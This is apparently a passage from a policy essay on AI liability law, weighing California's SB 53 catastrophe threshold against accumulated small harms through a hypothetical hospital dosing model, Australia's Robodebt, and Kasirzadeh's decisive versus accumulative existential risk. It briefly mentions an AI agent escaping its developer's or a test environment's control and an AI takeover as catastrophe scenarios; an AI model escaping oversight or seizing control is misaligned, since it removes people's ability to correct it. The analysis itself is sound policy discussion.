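Suppose 2,000 hospitals use the same frontier model to recommend drug doses, and a doctor approves each dose. After an update, the model sometimes misreads kidney tests. Over two years, 10,000 patients are seriously injured, an average of five per hospital and about 14 a day across the country.

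Even if a court treated each day's injuries as one incident, no day would come close to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties. A lawyer for the state could argue that the faulty update was a single incident with 10,000 victims, but the injuries would still fall outside the law's definition because the model did not help anyone make a weapon, did not escape its developer's control and did not do anything that would be a crime if a human did it.

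A single hospital probably wouldn't notice either. If a typical hospital has 40 similar injuries every two years anyway, the fault raises the number to 45, which is within the normal variation of about 6. But anyone who combined the records of all 2,000 hospitals would easily see the problem, because the total would rise from 80,000 to 90,000, and it normally varies by only about 280.

Suppose each injury costs $400,000, and only one patient in 20 discovers the mistake and sues successfully. By contrast, suppose an AI agent carries out a cyberattack that injures 60 people in one day, and all of them sue.

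| | Dosing errors | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| People seriously injured | 10,000 | 60 |
| Total harm | $4 billion | $24 million |
| A catastrophic risk under SB 53? | No | Yes |
| Damages the developer pays | $200 million | $24 million |

A monitoring system that cost $300 million and prevented all the dosing errors would be an excellent investment for society, but the developer would lose $100 million by buying it. Damages fail to deter the largest disasters because the company runs out of money. Here the company could pay, but damages fail to deter it because most victims never claim compensation.

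The patients need someone to combine the records, a log of the doses the model recommended, and a practical way to sue together, none of which a lower casualty threshold would provide. Ordinary regulation may already provide some of this. If the dosing software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must report serious injuries it may have caused to the Food and Drug Administration, usually within 30 days of learning of them. A general-purpose chatbot that gives the same bad advice might have no such regulator.

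Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm that built up in this way, although it used a simple formula rather than AI. Between 2015 and 2019 the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, and demanded repayment from people who often owed nothing. A federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. Few of them could have afforded to fight the government alone. A class action won refunds and compensation, but only after the scheme had operated for years.

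### Kasirzadeh's two routes to catastrophe

Many small harms might also combine into something much worse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a sudden event such as an AI takeover destroys humanity or its prospects, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. The smaller disruptions come from familiar problems with AI: a lack of accountability, bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political, economic or environmental instability.

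An invented example shows how this could happen. A society has a resilience score, R, that starts at 100, and its yearly chance of a shock too large to survive is (10 ÷ R)², or 1 percent at first. Each year, AI-related harms lower the score by 5 points and repairs restore 3. After 25 years the score is 50 and the yearly chance of collapse is 4 percent. Yet the first year's net loss raises the chance by only about 0.04 percentage points, which few people would call catastrophic.

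A single-incident definition misses this process at every stage. Each harm is too small to qualify, and the harms come from many companies. The final shock might be a war or a storm unrelated to any AI model. Even if an AI cyberattack were the final shock, a report on it would come after most of the damage. Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", so the problem extends beyond American statutes.

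If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing present harms also reduces existential risk, so the choice between them is partly a false one. But this holds only if harms build up faster than society repairs them. With 5 points of repair a year instead of 3, the risk in the example would never rise. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere and scientists can measure them. Nobody has a comparable measure of lost trust or weakened institutions, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting a critical threshold to other work.

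Legislators therefore can't simply replace "single incident" with "accumulated harm" in a definition. They could require regulators to publish combined figures on injuries, fraud and outages involving AI, and to investigate when those figures rise. Ordinary law also matters, since lawsuits, recalls and new safety rules are some of the ways a society repairs damage.

### Which replies depend on ordinary claims?

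Supporters of catastrophe laws answer that these laws can operate alongside the law on individual harms, but that is true only if they leave ordinary claims intact. The Great American AI Act would preserve those claims, even for product liability, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

Other wording might end those claims. When Congress considered blocking state regulation of AI in 2025, a Senate Commerce Committee document warned that this would prevent wrongful-death suits, because the Supreme Court has treated common-law claims as a form of regulation. A draft from Senator Blackburn's office says it would not override "generally applicable law". That should protect a negligence claim but would not clearly protect a statute written for chatbots, such as SB 243.

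Lawsuits are only one way to get the evidence that small accidents can provide about larger ones. If Congress barred lawsuits, a regulator could still require companies to report accidents. But SB 53 would not require a report on any of the 10,000 dosing injuries, so a lawsuit might give outsiders their first chance to see the developer's records. The evidence is also useful only for related dangers. An agent's escape from a test environment may reveal something about a worse escape, whereas a misread kidney test mainly shows that the developer did not monitor its updates.

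Some safeguards would work against both kinds of harm even without private lawsuits. Independent tests, activity logs, staged updates and the ability to withdraw a faulty model could have protected the hospital patients, and could also help contain an escaped agent. Other measures address only one kind of harm. Screening a model for help with biological weapons, for example, does nothing about biased hiring. A strict liability rule like Trahan's could encourage care across a wide range of accidents, but only if victims can sue.

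Keeping existing legal claims is also not enough if they have gaps. Stanciuc reports that Weil thinks an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and leave nobody legally responsible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. People who object to a separate law of catastrophe because they think ordinary law is enough first need to close the gap Weil describes.

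A catastrophe law can weaken ordinary claims even if it never mentions them. The developer of the dosing model could tell a jury that it had published and followed the safety framework the state required. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, though not as a complete defence. But a framework about weapons and escaped agents has nothing to do with kidney tests, and legislators could prevent confusion between the two by stating that compliance with the catastrophe rules is no defence to a claim about a different kind of harm.
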